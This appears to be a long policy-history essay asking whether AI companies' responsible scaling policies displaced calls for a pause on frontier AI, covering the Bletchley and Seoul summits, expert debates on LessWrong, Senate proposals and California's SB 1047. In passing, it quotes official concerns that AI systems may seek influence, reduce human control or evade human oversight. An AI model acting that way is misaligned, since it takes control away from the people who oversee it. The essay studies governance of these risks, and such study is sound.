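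The changes that Bloomberg's report does reveal made the declaration milder about the dangers.

| Subject | Draft, 16 October | Declaration, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Where catastrophic harm could come from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
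| Which developers have a special responsibility | Those whose AI is "potentially dangerous" | Those whose AI is "potentially harmful" |

The negotiators could not keep the word "dangerous" in the Bletchley declaration, so they were unlikely to agree on a halt. Fortune (2023) described the declaration as a snapshot of how 28 countries and the EU understood AI's promises and risks, and called this unsurprising after a "flurry of lobbying". So many people were lobbying at once that it is difficult to attribute a particular omission to any one group.

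Control AI appears to be the only source for its claim that Sunak refused to use the term. The claim is consistent with his speeches, since neither his Royal Society speech nor his closing speech at the summit, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023), mentions scaling policies. In the closing speech he claimed four achievements: the declaration, an international scientific report on AI, an agreement on testing, and a series of further summits.

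Even if Sunak avoided the term, his ministers used it. Donelan chaired the session on "Responsible Capability Scaling policies". According to the chair's summary, which Britain issued in its own name, participants welcomed the government's guide and "pushed all frontier AI developers" to develop and publish more such policies. Control AI is right that countries did not endorse scaling policies in the text they signed, but wrong to suggest that it had reversed official support for them, because the British government kept promoting them throughout the summit.

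The claim about extinction is partly right. Sunak publicly took the risk seriously, which was unusual for a head of government, but he also called it uncertain and unlikely.

### Who raised a pause at Bletchley

A pause came up in a closed-door roundtable on losing control of AI. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes notes on the discussion from its chair, Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister. By her account, participants thought existing models posed no existential risk but could not rule it out for future ones. More substantive action in the near term "may be suitable", including tighter restrictions on some aspects of frontier AI development, or "potentially even a pause" in them. This would let people enjoy the benefits of existing AI while researchers worked on safety.

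Teo's summary added that such measures would work only if governments could prevent "bad actors" from getting round them. Sunak had given the same problem as a reason to refuse a moratorium, but this group treated it as something to solve first. The passage is evidence that the pause demand reached the first step of the traction scale and came close to the second. It is not an endorsement, because Teo was summarising a discussion and the notes do not name anyone who favoured a pause.

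The idea of a pause went no further. The chair's summary of 2 November lists eight "more ambitious policies" to discuss at later summits, and a pause is not among them. The closest is a suggestion that governments might presume models dangerous until developers prove them safe, so each model would have to pass "gates" before deployment. Another would have governments test models early in training. The UK government's separate roundtable notes for the second day, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), record no discussion of limits on development.

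According to Donelan's notes on the session on scaling policies, participants thought companies were making "significant progress" but needed to develop their policies further within "months, not years". They also agreed that company policies were "just the baseline" and did not replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate. A supporter of the preemption charge might suspect that the session made a pause seem unnecessary, but these notes are evidence against that.

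No delegation appears to have proposed a pause, although one could have done so privately without the chairs recording it. The Americans were the most active, and talked about standards. Vice President Kamala Harris called for immediate action on "the full spectrum" of AI's risks in a London speech during the summit, according to Quartz. She announced an American AI safety institute that would write guidelines for testing, two days after President Biden signed his executive order. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) concluded that the United States did not want to cede leadership on AI to Britain. The two allies were competing over who would test AI, and neither was pressing to halt its development.

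China signed the declaration and sent a vice minister, Wu, who spoke about safety and governance. Its government does not appear to have publicly proposed any limit on development at the summit. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the roundtable on unpredictable advances, where participants wanted developers to test new models rigorously in secure conditions.

Some Chinese scientists went much further in a personal capacity. Around the time of the summit, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang joined Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced in full. They called for "red lines" that would require the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed them. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their systems would not cross these lines. Russell said that developers who could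 not show this "cannot build or deploy their systems."

That proposal is structured like a scaling policy, except that a regulator decides instead of the company. It also shows that prominent Chinese researchers were willing to support compulsory limits, even though many American officials assumed China would never slow down. But Yao and Zhang did not speak for the Chinese government, and the summit's most concrete agreement, on government-led tests of new models, did not include China. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU as supporters of the agreement.

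The summit faced little outside pressure. PauseAI (2023), a protest group, called on the politicians at Bletchley to immediately ban the creation of superintelligent AI and to put safety before economic growth. Perrigo saw only a "small coterie" of its supporters at the gate on the first day.

At the summit, Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Inflection, told reporters that he disagreed with calls for a pause but expected the industry to have to consider one "very seriously" within about five years, as models became up to a thousand times larger. He favored waiting because models of GPT-4's size had shown no evidence of catastrophic harm. He did not argue that companies' safety policies had made a pause unnecessary, although Inflection had just published its own safety policy.

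Some delegates thought the summit brought an enforceable pause closer by starting to build the international framework it would need. Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture and one of the attendees most outspoken about existential risk, told Perrigo that Bletchley was the kind of place "where the groundwork gets laid". On this view, the lack of a proposal in 2023 mattered less than whether governments kept meeting.

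### Bletchley without scaling policies

Even if Control AI's account is right and its campaign stopped 28 countries from endorsing scaling policies, keeping that endorsement out of the declaration was not enough to produce a moratorium, since none followed.

This is only a limited test of the preemption charge, because the policies still existed even though the declaration omitted them. The host government had recommended them five days earlier. In the narrow counterfactual, no policies would have existed to influence who came to Bletchley, what attendees discussed, or what officials considered feasible.

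Responsible scaling policies probably had little effect on the invitations. Ten companies joined the closed session on testing, and two of them, Mistral and xAI, are not on the government's list of companies that had published safety policies. Evidently, a company did not need a policy to attend. The government needed the leading developers there anyway, because it wanted access to their models.

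Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". Her complaint has some force, since the guide consisted partly of practices that companies had already adopted. But she feared that industry would shape regulation to entrench its own position. The government could have been too close to companies without having come near a pause, and it would have been no less close to them without responsible scaling policies.

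Scaling policies had more influence on the sessions. Without them, the government would have lost one of the nine areas in its guide and the main subject of one of its eight roundtables. Six of the other eight areas were based on the White House commitments, so Donelan could still have asked companies what they were doing about safety. She might have used the freed time to discuss compulsory standards. Licensing was already on the agenda of another roundtable, on what national governments should do, and participants elsewhere at the summit were asking for binding rules. A pause was a less likely replacement, because the summit's objectives left little room for one and its host had rejected the idea.

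An effect on what officials thought feasible is harder to rule out. A civil servant who spent October writing about thresholds and preparations to pause could easily come to see stopping as something for companies to manage internally. The order of events on 26 and 27 October fits that explanation, and the published documents could not disprove it, because officials would not need to record an option they had stopped considering.

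But this explanation works only if these officials had been considering a government pause, and their ministers gave them little reason to. On the eve of the summit, at a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters, Donelan told technology executives that the biggest risk was "missing out on all these incredible opportunities". She worried that frightening people would slow the use of AI in the health service and transport. These would have been reasons to avoid a pause even if no company had promised to hold back.

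The British evidence is mixed, but it better supports the version of the charge about stricter law. Several participants at Bletchley said that governments would eventually have to make voluntary commitments legally binding, which is the stepping-stone effect in its simplest form. Sunak moved slightly in that direction. In October he had made a principle of not rushing to regulate, but at his closing press conference, according to LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models*, he indicated that the approach would probably need a basis in law. He was at least as willing to legislate after seven companies had published their policies as before. But he left office eight months later without having introduced a law on frontier AI.

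## Whether AI safety experts would have asked for a pause instead

The officials who rejected a pause in 2023 did not give scaling policies as a reason. But few politicians can judge the dangers of AI themselves, so most rely on researchers, funders and campaigners to tell them what to worry about and what to do. The indirect form of the preemption charge is that scaling policies influenced these advisers. On this account, people who thought AI development should stop recommended company policies instead, and officials never learned how many experts wanted a halt.

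This version is harder to refute because it could be true even if no minister read a scaling policy. But it assumes that, without scaling policies, the advisers would have asked for a pause, and that officials would have responded more favorably to them than to the signatories of the pause letter.

### The argument of October 2023

Safety experts were arguing about this in public within weeks of Anthropic's first policy, mainly on two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The angriest critics were Connor Leahy, the chief executive of Conjecture, and his co-founder Gabriel Alfour. In *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* (2023), they described repeatedly hearing the argument that stopping would be best but is infeasible, and that people who ask for it lose influence, so it is better to ask for something milder. They called this lying because it predictably misled others about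 what experts believed.

Their newest example was scaling policies, which they said many safety experts endorsed much more loudly than they voiced their private belief that "in a saner world" all progress towards human-level AI would stop. As a result, people had often told the pair that theirs was a minority view, even among those who worried about AI. They also complained that Amodei was using Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look extreme. When Amodei explained the policy on a podcast on 6 October, he did call a pause the most extreme version of one side's position, and said that it didn't make much sense to him.

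Some readers rejected the accusation of lying. One pointed out that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 if $15 is more likely to pass. Another asked whether most people at the companies and funders believed that all progress should stop. If they didn't, scaling policies were not hiding a consensus for a pause.

METR had given the critics some grounds for complaint. The September text, *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Practices* (2023), offered the policies as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted moratoriums and people who thought it too early to worry. That wording implied that people who wanted moratoriums should settle for less. In the 26 October version, METR instead described the policies as having "broad appeal" to both groups and as a first step that companies could take themselves.

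Evan Hubinger, the best-known defender of the policies that month, was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. He argued that anyone who wanted a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should therefore campaign for scaling policies to include that condition. Under this approach, companies would adopt the policies first and governments would later make them compulsory.

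Several readers disputed his complaint that pause advocates had no concrete proposal. The letter had specified a minimum length and a threshold, and one reader was still "very much willing to defend" both. Another wanted development to resume once scientists understood much better how to build advanced AI safely, and argued that nobody could yet define a test for that condition. That answer is reasonable for a campaigner, but a legislator drafting a moratorium would still have had to decide when it ended.

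One critic made the indirect charge almost in full in a long reply to Hubinger. The critic feared that policymakers would get "a misleadingly positive impression" of scaling policies, because Anthropic's policy was vague about the safeguards for the most dangerous models. The critic wanted METR and Anthropic to tell governments plainly that voluntary commitments were insufficient and that a moratorium or a licensing regime would be better. Hubinger replied that he agreed. They disagreed more about what the policies' supporters were emphasising than about what governments should do.

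### Would the policies help or hinder regulation?

Siméon Campos, founder of the non-profit SaferAI, had spent most of the year working on AI standards. He compared scaling policies with ISO 31000, an international risk management standard. An organisation following it first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then searches systematically for hazards, estimates how likely and severe they are, and reduces the total risk below that limit. American regulators, for example, require nuclear reactor designs to keep the expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

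Scaling policies specified tests for particular abilities without setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so outsiders could not tell whether a model that passed was safe enough. Campos informally asked forecasters and safety researchers about models at level 3 of Anthropic's scale, and some put the chance that such a model would cause human extinction at more than 1% a year.

Campos also objected to an escape clause that METR had suggested. It would allow a developer that had tried everything else, including lobbying for regulation, to continue scaling if less careful rivals were racing ahead, provided it admitted openly that this was no longer safe. Campos thought the clause made the commitments worthless, since every company believes it is more responsible than its rivals. He expected policymakers to accept weak policies anyway, because the policies seemed to offer safety without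 slowing progress. He wanted governments to enforce proper risk management instead. His criticism supports the charge that the policies preempted stricter law much better than the charge that they preempted a pause.

Paul Christiano, who had supplied much of the thinking behind scaling policies, expected them to make regulation easier. He had worked at OpenAI, had founded the research group that METR grew out of, and was a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that voluntary policies could not replace law but could show regulators what companies were already able to do and make serious precautions seem normal. He would have had significant reservations about them if he had thought they would make regulation harder. The discussion below his post includes an argument that a pause is much more feasible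 once good safety standards exist and tests have produced evidence of danger.

Holden Karnofsky had more influence over money than the others. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and was married to Anthropic's president, which gave him a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Karnofsky (2026) recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he worked with METR during 2023 to develop and promote responsible scaling policies. In October of that year he defended them as a compromise, arguing that people who thought the dangers far-fetched, people who expected to solve them without stopping, and people who cared more about America's lead could all agree that certain test results would justify a pause, even though few would support one immediately.

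Karnofsky acknowledged the risk that governments might see the policies as sufficient and decline to regulate, but he thought the risk was low. If there was strong political support for going beyond what companies wanted, he reasoned, governments would treat the companies' policies as a minimum. Without that support, he thought industry standards that included conditional pauses would be a major benefit.

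The weakness of this argument is that it treats political support as fixed. The long reply to Hubinger had already made the opposite point, that the odds of a moratorium "are not independent of our actions" and fall each time a respected organisation calls one unrealistic. The central disagreement in the indirect charge is how much experts influence political support. Scaling policies were a sensible use of limited influence if experts mostly respond to political conditions. But if experts help to create those conditions, their restraint may have contributed to the lack of support they gave as their reason for holding back.

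### Whether the defenders wanted a pause

All three defenders stated their views on a pause in October 2023.

| | View of a pause in principle | Reasons for not making it their main demand |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | The world should pause now, limiting chip production and new algorithms as well as training, perhaps for decades | Too few people shared his view of the risk; a partial pause might backfire |
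| Christiano | A lasting, enforced, global pause that included hardware would reduce risk further than scaling policies | It would be costly and politically difficult; a pause only in the West might move development elsewhere |
| Hubinger | Sympathised with people who wanted an indefinite stop | It was not yet realistic, and it asked companies and governments to give up too much |

Leahy and Alfour were therefore right that some leading supporters of scaling policies thought a halt would be better. Karnofsky put the chance of a disaster comparable to a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and in much the same way as before. But by the end of the month these supporters had publicly said what the critics accused them of hiding, and anyone advising a government could have quoted them.

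The kind of pause they favoured was also not one a government could have ordered quickly. Karnofsky thought that a moratorium passed by Congress with broad public support would probably be good, but that one imposed by executive order, which the next president might overturn, would be bad if enforcement was patchy and progress in chips and algorithms continued. He held both opinions with little confidence. Someone with these views might have supported a pause bill that was already popular, but would have been unlikely to lead a campaign for one.

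These three also do not appear to have campaigned for a government pause in the six months between the letter and Anthropic's policy, when they had no published alternative to abandon. Critics can reply that Karnofsky and METR were already developing the alternative for part of that time. That is fair, but it means the scaling policies resulted from these experts' preference for conditional limits, though they may also have contributed to it. Without the policies, the same people would probably have looked for another conditional measure, such as compulsory testing.

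### What governments heard

The clearest examples of experts softening their message to legislators come from before the first scaling policy. At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked him about jobs. Altman answered the question about jobs. After Marcus objected that Altman had never said what his worst fear was, Altman said it was causing "significant harm to the world".

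A reader recounted this exchange in a comment on Leahy and Gabe's essay to explain why critics distrusted the companies. The reader also noted that Amodei had recently implied a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe on a podcast, but gave no such estimate in his Senate testimony in July. Both men had commercial reasons for caution. But Bengio and Russell, who had no AI company to protect and had signed the pause letter, did not ask senators for a pause that summer either. Evidently, advisers could decide that a pause was the wrong request even without a scaling policy.

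There is less evidence about private advice. Christiano wrote that he had mostly promoted voluntary policies where the likely alternative seemed to be "less rather than more action". If he judged those conversations correctly, officials would have been left with weaker proposals without scaling policies. Leahy and Alfour, who had also talked to politicians, reported that the policies made their case harder to argue. None of the three names an official or a meeting, so it is impossible to tell whose experience was more typical.

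### Who found the promise reassuring

Later testimony shows more clearly that scaling policies reassured people within the AI safety community. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) recalled that many people who feared for humanity's survival had regarded the policies as a compromise. They accepted that a company could continue for the time being because it would have to pause if it could not meet its own conditions. This kind of relief would be expected if the preemption charge were correct, though here it was felt by experts rather than officials.

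Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. He believed they had benefited personally, because it persuaded critics to stop objecting to their work there. Others wrote that people had made career decisions relying on the promise.

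Karnofsky replied in the discussion of his post that there was probably some truth in these claims, but he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had relied on it. He had accepted in the post that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding commitment to pause.

The promise mostly reassured people who were not demanding a halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called in 2023 for governments to shut down advanced AI development, wrote after Anthropic dropped its promise that he had never had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy. Leahy and Alfour attacked it within weeks. Scaling policies seem to have influenced mainly moderates, who might otherwise have criticised Anthropic more, refused to work there or pressed for tougher rules. Few of them would have led a campaign for a moratorium.

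### Where the money and staff went

What experts worked on and what funders paid for matter as well as their opinions. In his comment, Habryka described a choice the AI safety community faced around 2023. One group wanted to persuade policymakers that AI progress was already too fast and should be slowed directly, for instance by limiting the computing power used in training. The other wanted companies and governments to commit to slowing down if tests revealed certain dangers. Habryka estimated that about 60% of the community's talent and funding moved to the second plan, much of it through METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models. He thought no other decision had affected so much of the field's staffing, and called the effort "a huge waste of resources".

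Other participants in the discussion disputed almost every part of this account:

- Beth Barnes, METR's founder, said that only two or three of its current staff had left full-time technical safety jobs to join. A critic listed more than a dozen employees with earlier links to the field, but Barnes answered that most had been students, grant-makers or part-time contractors.
- One reader pointed to the large amount of research on understanding and reducing misalignment, which did not depend on company commitments. The same reader thought that METR and Apollo had moved away from the strategy at least a year earlier.
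- Karnofsky said that interest in testing models for danger was older than scaling policies and had always attracted more resources than the policies did.

Habryka first suggested that most safety work at Anthropic was organised around its scaling policy, but later reduced his estimate to between 15% and 20% of the company's work. He also replied that technical researchers were not the scarcest resource, because organisers and good communicators were more valuable. That is a better argument for the critics, since a campaign aimed at governments would have needed organisers and communicators.

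The 60% figure is Habryka's impression and isn't based on a count of grants. He was well placed to judge, having evaluated grant applications from METR and Apollo, and he remembered scaling policies being central to the case for funding them. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show where the money would have gone without scaling policies. A funder who doubted that a pause was achievable, as Karnofsky did, could have spent it on technical research.

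There is little sign that organised support for a pause shrank after September 2023. Control AI started the following month and was still paying for national polls in January 2025. Groups supporting a pause were small when scaling policies appeared and remained poorly funded compared with technical research. In the 2026 discussion, one campaigner still asked why there was no significant money for raising public awareness. The same campaigner had promoted a treaty that would halt development under certain conditions, and would gladly have accepted an immediate pause, but thought there was "no appetite for either".

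### Second thoughts in 2025 and 2026

Several participants have since reconsidered their positions. At the start of 2025, a reviewer of Hubinger's post still found it mostly reasonable, but thought his plan looked worse than it had in 2023. Anthropic had not yet written detailed requirements for its more dangerous levels, and governments seemed unlikely to make scaling policies compulsory. The reviewer concluded that Hubinger's title would have been roughly right about policies backed by international regulation, but was wrong about voluntary ones.

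Hubinger conceded much of this in 2026. In comments on Karnofsky's post, he wrote that the case for scaling policies had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which was now "extremely unlikely to happen". Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduced that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like". One participant in the discussion told Habryka that his view of scaling policies had "aged better than mine".

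By this time Karnofsky had moved to Anthropic, where he led the rewrite that removed the promise to pause from the company's policy. In his 2026 post he wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had hoped company policies would become a minimum for regulation. Some laws came to require developers to have a policy of this general kind, but he did not think governments had come close to requiring a pause under any circumstances. In his experience, policymakers cared enormously about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down.

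In a footnote to the post, Karnofsky wrote that he thought the prospects for aggressive regulation were "roughly at their peak" when scaling policies first appeared. Critics could argue from this that leading experts promoted a voluntary measure just when asking for more was most likely to succeed. But political will for slowing AI down had fallen far short of Karnofsky's hopes, and he took this as even stronger evidence against campaigning for an immediate pause than against scaling policies.

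Habryka's answer is the most useful testimony from either side, because he was among the harshest critics of the scaling-policy strategy and had no reason to excuse it. He said a sudden pause in 2023 had never seemed feasible to him, and that putting much effort into one would have been a waste of time. He wished experts had spoken to policymakers directly about the risk of extinction. In his experience, almost every policymaker who thought about it seriously concluded that preventing superintelligent AI was essential. He would then have pressed for measures that slowed development gradually, such as legal liability for harm, taxes on chips, strict audits and limits on new data centres.

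### If they had all asked for a pause

Suppose in the autumn of 2023 Karnofsky, Christiano, Hubinger and everyone who respected them had publicly asked governments to halt the training of more powerful models. Journalists would have covered it, and people would have stopped telling Leahy and Alfour that they spoke for a minority. A request from inside the companies would have been especially striking. Karnofsky said in 2026 that the leader in a race is the most credible person to propose a draw.

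Officials had already heard requests for a pause from signatories who included some of the most distinguished researchers in the field. More signatures would not have changed officials' objections about China, enforcement and lost benefits. Safety experts might have worked out ways to verify a pause and helped to persuade Chinese colleagues, but that would have taken years. Other researchers would also have opposed them, since many considered the danger remote or far-fetched.

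The heads of the leading companies were best placed to change officials' minds, and they would not have asked for a pause if scaling policies hadn't existed. Altman had opposed one before OpenAI had a policy, and Amodei rejected the idea while promoting his company's policy. In early 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both doubted that any one company could slow down unless regulators were involved. A reader of Karnofsky's post argued that Anthropic should therefore be telling the public that a general pause was possible and desirable, because developers help to create the political will that they regret is missing. This is a strong criticism of the companies' leaders, but it would apply equally if they had never written a scaling policy.

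The experts could have had more influence on stricter legislation. To win votes for their licensing framework, Blumenthal and Hawley needed people who could explain to other senators which models were dangerous and how a regulator would test them. Christiano, Karnofsky and METR's staff were unusually well qualified to do that, and all of them thought regulation was necessary. The framework would have had a better chance if they had put as much effort into it as they put into company policies that autumn, although Congress was passing very little technology legislation.

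## The Seoul commitments and California's SB 1047 in 2024

In 2024 governments themselves began to use the idea behind scaling policies. Britain and South Korea made it the main result of a summit in Seoul in May, and California's legislature tried to make it law in August. The substitution effect is most plausible in Seoul, because ministers there accepted a promise from companies on a matter they could have regulated. California is the best test of whether such promises took away legislators' interest in binding rules.

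### What sixteen companies promised

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the leading American developers, Mistral of France, Zhipu of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. A promise from most of an industry may reassure people more than a promise from one company. Under the text that the UK government released, each signatory would:

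1. assess the risks of its most advanced models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it reduced them;
3. explain which safeguards would keep the risks below those thresholds;
4. continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risks would stay below them, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model at all.

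Each company also had to publish a safety framework covering these points before the next summit, in France in early 2025. This extended the conditional pause from a handful of developers to sixteen.

The terms were loose. Companies chose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments only "as appropriate". They could change their approach if they publicly explained why, and could withhold commercially sensitive details. No regulator would check their judgement, and there was no penalty for breaking their commitments.

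The document also repeated all eight of the White House commitments of July 2023, almost item by item, which gives an unusually good idea of what the summit might have produced in the narrow counterfactual. Britain and South Korea could still have collected sixteen signatures for those eight promises, but the agreement would have lacked the thresholds and the promise to stop. Scaling policies therefore made the Seoul agreement stricter, unless, without them, governments would have written their own limits.

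### How governments used the promise

In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), as reproduced by the Australian government, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union mentioned the companies' promises in one clause. They recognised the "particular responsibility" of frontier developers and "note[d] the Frontier AI Safety Commitments". They used the warmer verb "welcome" for a statement on safety research, so they did not make a point of endorsing the companies' promises.

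The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier AI. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the point at which a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the French summit. Their two examples of severe risk were models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. They did not say what a government would do if a model became that dangerous. China took part in the talks but did not sign.

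In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Donelan, still Britain's technology secretary, said companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would set "thresholds where risks become severe". Under this plan, companies would decide when to stop, though governments would help define the danger. No other official statement from these years comes as close to describing company commitments as a substitute for government action.

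Governments then put less effort into their half of the plan. The French summit in February 2025 appears to have produced no agreed thresholds, although more companies had joined the commitments by then. The companies' promises may have made the unfinished work seem less urgent. But the United States also had a new administration, and J.D. Vance, now vice president, warned against excessive regulation at the summit.

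Most of the supporters quoted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* did not treat the commitments as a replacement for law. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models, but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, said the commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said they set a precedent for global standards, but did not say whether those standards should be compulsory.

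### Stricter proposals before the summit

No government appears to have brought a stricter proposal to Seoul and then dropped it. The stricter proposals came from protesters and scientists.

PauseAI wanted the Seoul summit to produce a treaty. Its *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* explained that a true pause had to be international because countries were racing each other just as companies were. The group's supporters protested in thirteen countries on 13 May. Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, counted about 20 outside the technology department in London. Fewer governments and companies planned to attend the summit than had gone to Bletchley, and KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* reported that PauseAI feared the meeting would achieve little.

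The scientists had much more standing. On 20 May *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by 25 experts including Bengio and Hinton. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, they wanted strict requirements that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities. They also wanted governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems, and to halt it in response to worrying capabilities until adequate protections were ready. Stuart Russell, one of the group, said the paper called for strict regulation, "not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry".

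This proposal was a scaling policy with a government in charge. It would also have been the easiest alternative to the companies' version for the summit to adopt, since ministers were already discussing thresholds.

The day after the paper came out, three of its authors, Bengio, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, praised the companies' voluntary commitments in the British press release. Critics of scaling policies could see this as a sign that public pressure for compulsory limits was easing, since the paper had asked for such limits only a day earlier. However, Bengio also repeated the demand for regulation, and Hadfield called the commitments a step towards it. There is also no sign that any delegation was about to take up the scientists' proposal. The summit's agenda was moving the other way. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* notes that the summit added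 innovation and inclusivity to the topic of safety.

The commitments most likely displaced government-set thresholds at Seoul, if they displaced anything. No government at the summit sponsored a moratorium, and the British co-host had called one unenforceable six months earlier.

### Congress in 2024

Four senators came closest to the scientists' position that spring. On 16 April the Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King sent their colleagues a plan for preventing AI from helping anyone build biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The plan (US Senate, 2024) covered future models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in President Biden's executive order. Developers would have to notify an oversight body before training such a model, build in safeguards against the four dangers, and obtain a licence before releasing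 it. The body could restrict a riskier model to vetted customers.

The plan did not include a halt to training, and the senators insisted that American companies must keep their advantage over foreign adversaries. The senators also did not rely on company policies. They drew their evidence from government agencies, national laboratories and outside researchers, and did not suggest that existing promises dealt with any of the four dangers.

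One reply came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI (2024) asked the senators for outside audits and for compulsory tests, during development, of whether a model could act dangerously on its own. It did not ask for a worldwide shutdown, although Yudkowsky had called for one. It also wanted regulators to lower the computing threshold over time, because the computation needed for a given capability was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2024 would take about an eighth as many two years later.

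MIRI cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's scaling policies to show that the companies themselves acknowledged the danger of autonomous models. It then argued that developers should not be "grading their own homework". This is a small example of the stepping-stone effect, because MIRI used the companies' own policies to argue for binding rules.

The Senate's official plan was much milder. In May, Chuck Schumer and the three senators who had run the closed forums with him published the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate* (2024). They had heard from more than 150 experts, including Tegmark and Musk, two prominent backers of the pause letter. Their most concrete proposal was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence. On safety, they asked committees to consider rules based on what AI systems can do and to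 work out when the law should require testing before release, but they did not propose a halt.

In one passage, the roadmap relied on voluntary restraint. The senators encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards". They did not name any company's policy, but they left the standards to industry for the time being. Critics can fairly count this as a sign that voluntary restraint was replacing compulsory rules, but it is a weak one because the senators asked committees in the same passage to explore such rules.

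Other explanations for the Senate's inaction are better documented. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) found that the roadmap and its accompanying material mentioned existential risk only once, and gave as one reason that some in the industry called such fears overblown. IBM was lobbying against licensing and argued that courts should instead hold companies liable for harm. The company had signed the Seoul commitments two weeks earlier, but its lobbyist's argument to reporters was about liability and open models. Romney did not expect Congress to pass his plan that year, "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly before an election.

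In December, the four senators and the Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced a weaker version of the plan as a bill. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Hassan's office, a new office would have 90 days to review a model's safeguards, with a "presumption of approval". Moran said they had listened to feedback from the technology industry, government and others. The bill's name, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, shows that they expected concern about American dominance to win votes. Congress ended its session a few weeks later without passing the bill.

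### What SB 1047 required

California's legislature went further than Congress. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, or SB 1047, on 7 February 2024. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered modified versions of those models if the modification took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. No model known at the time was large enough to be covered.

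The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the developer's tests and safeguards in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer would then have had to follow the protocol, review it every year, publish a redacted version and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor to check compliance.

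The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant promptly stopping a model's training and the operation of every copy the developer controlled. The protocol had to state when the developer would do this, but the bill let the company choose those conditions. In the June version, described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the state's attorney general could also ask a court to order a shutdown, but only if harm had occurred or a threat to public safety was imminent. This is the closest the bill came to a pause, though it would have stopped only one dangerous model and left every other developer free to continue.

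Much of SB 1047 was a scaling policy with legal force. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an early version listed the precautions and tests of "developers of comparable models" among its sources of good practice. Mowshowitz, who followed the bill closely, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required developers to write a safety policy, disclose it and keep to it.

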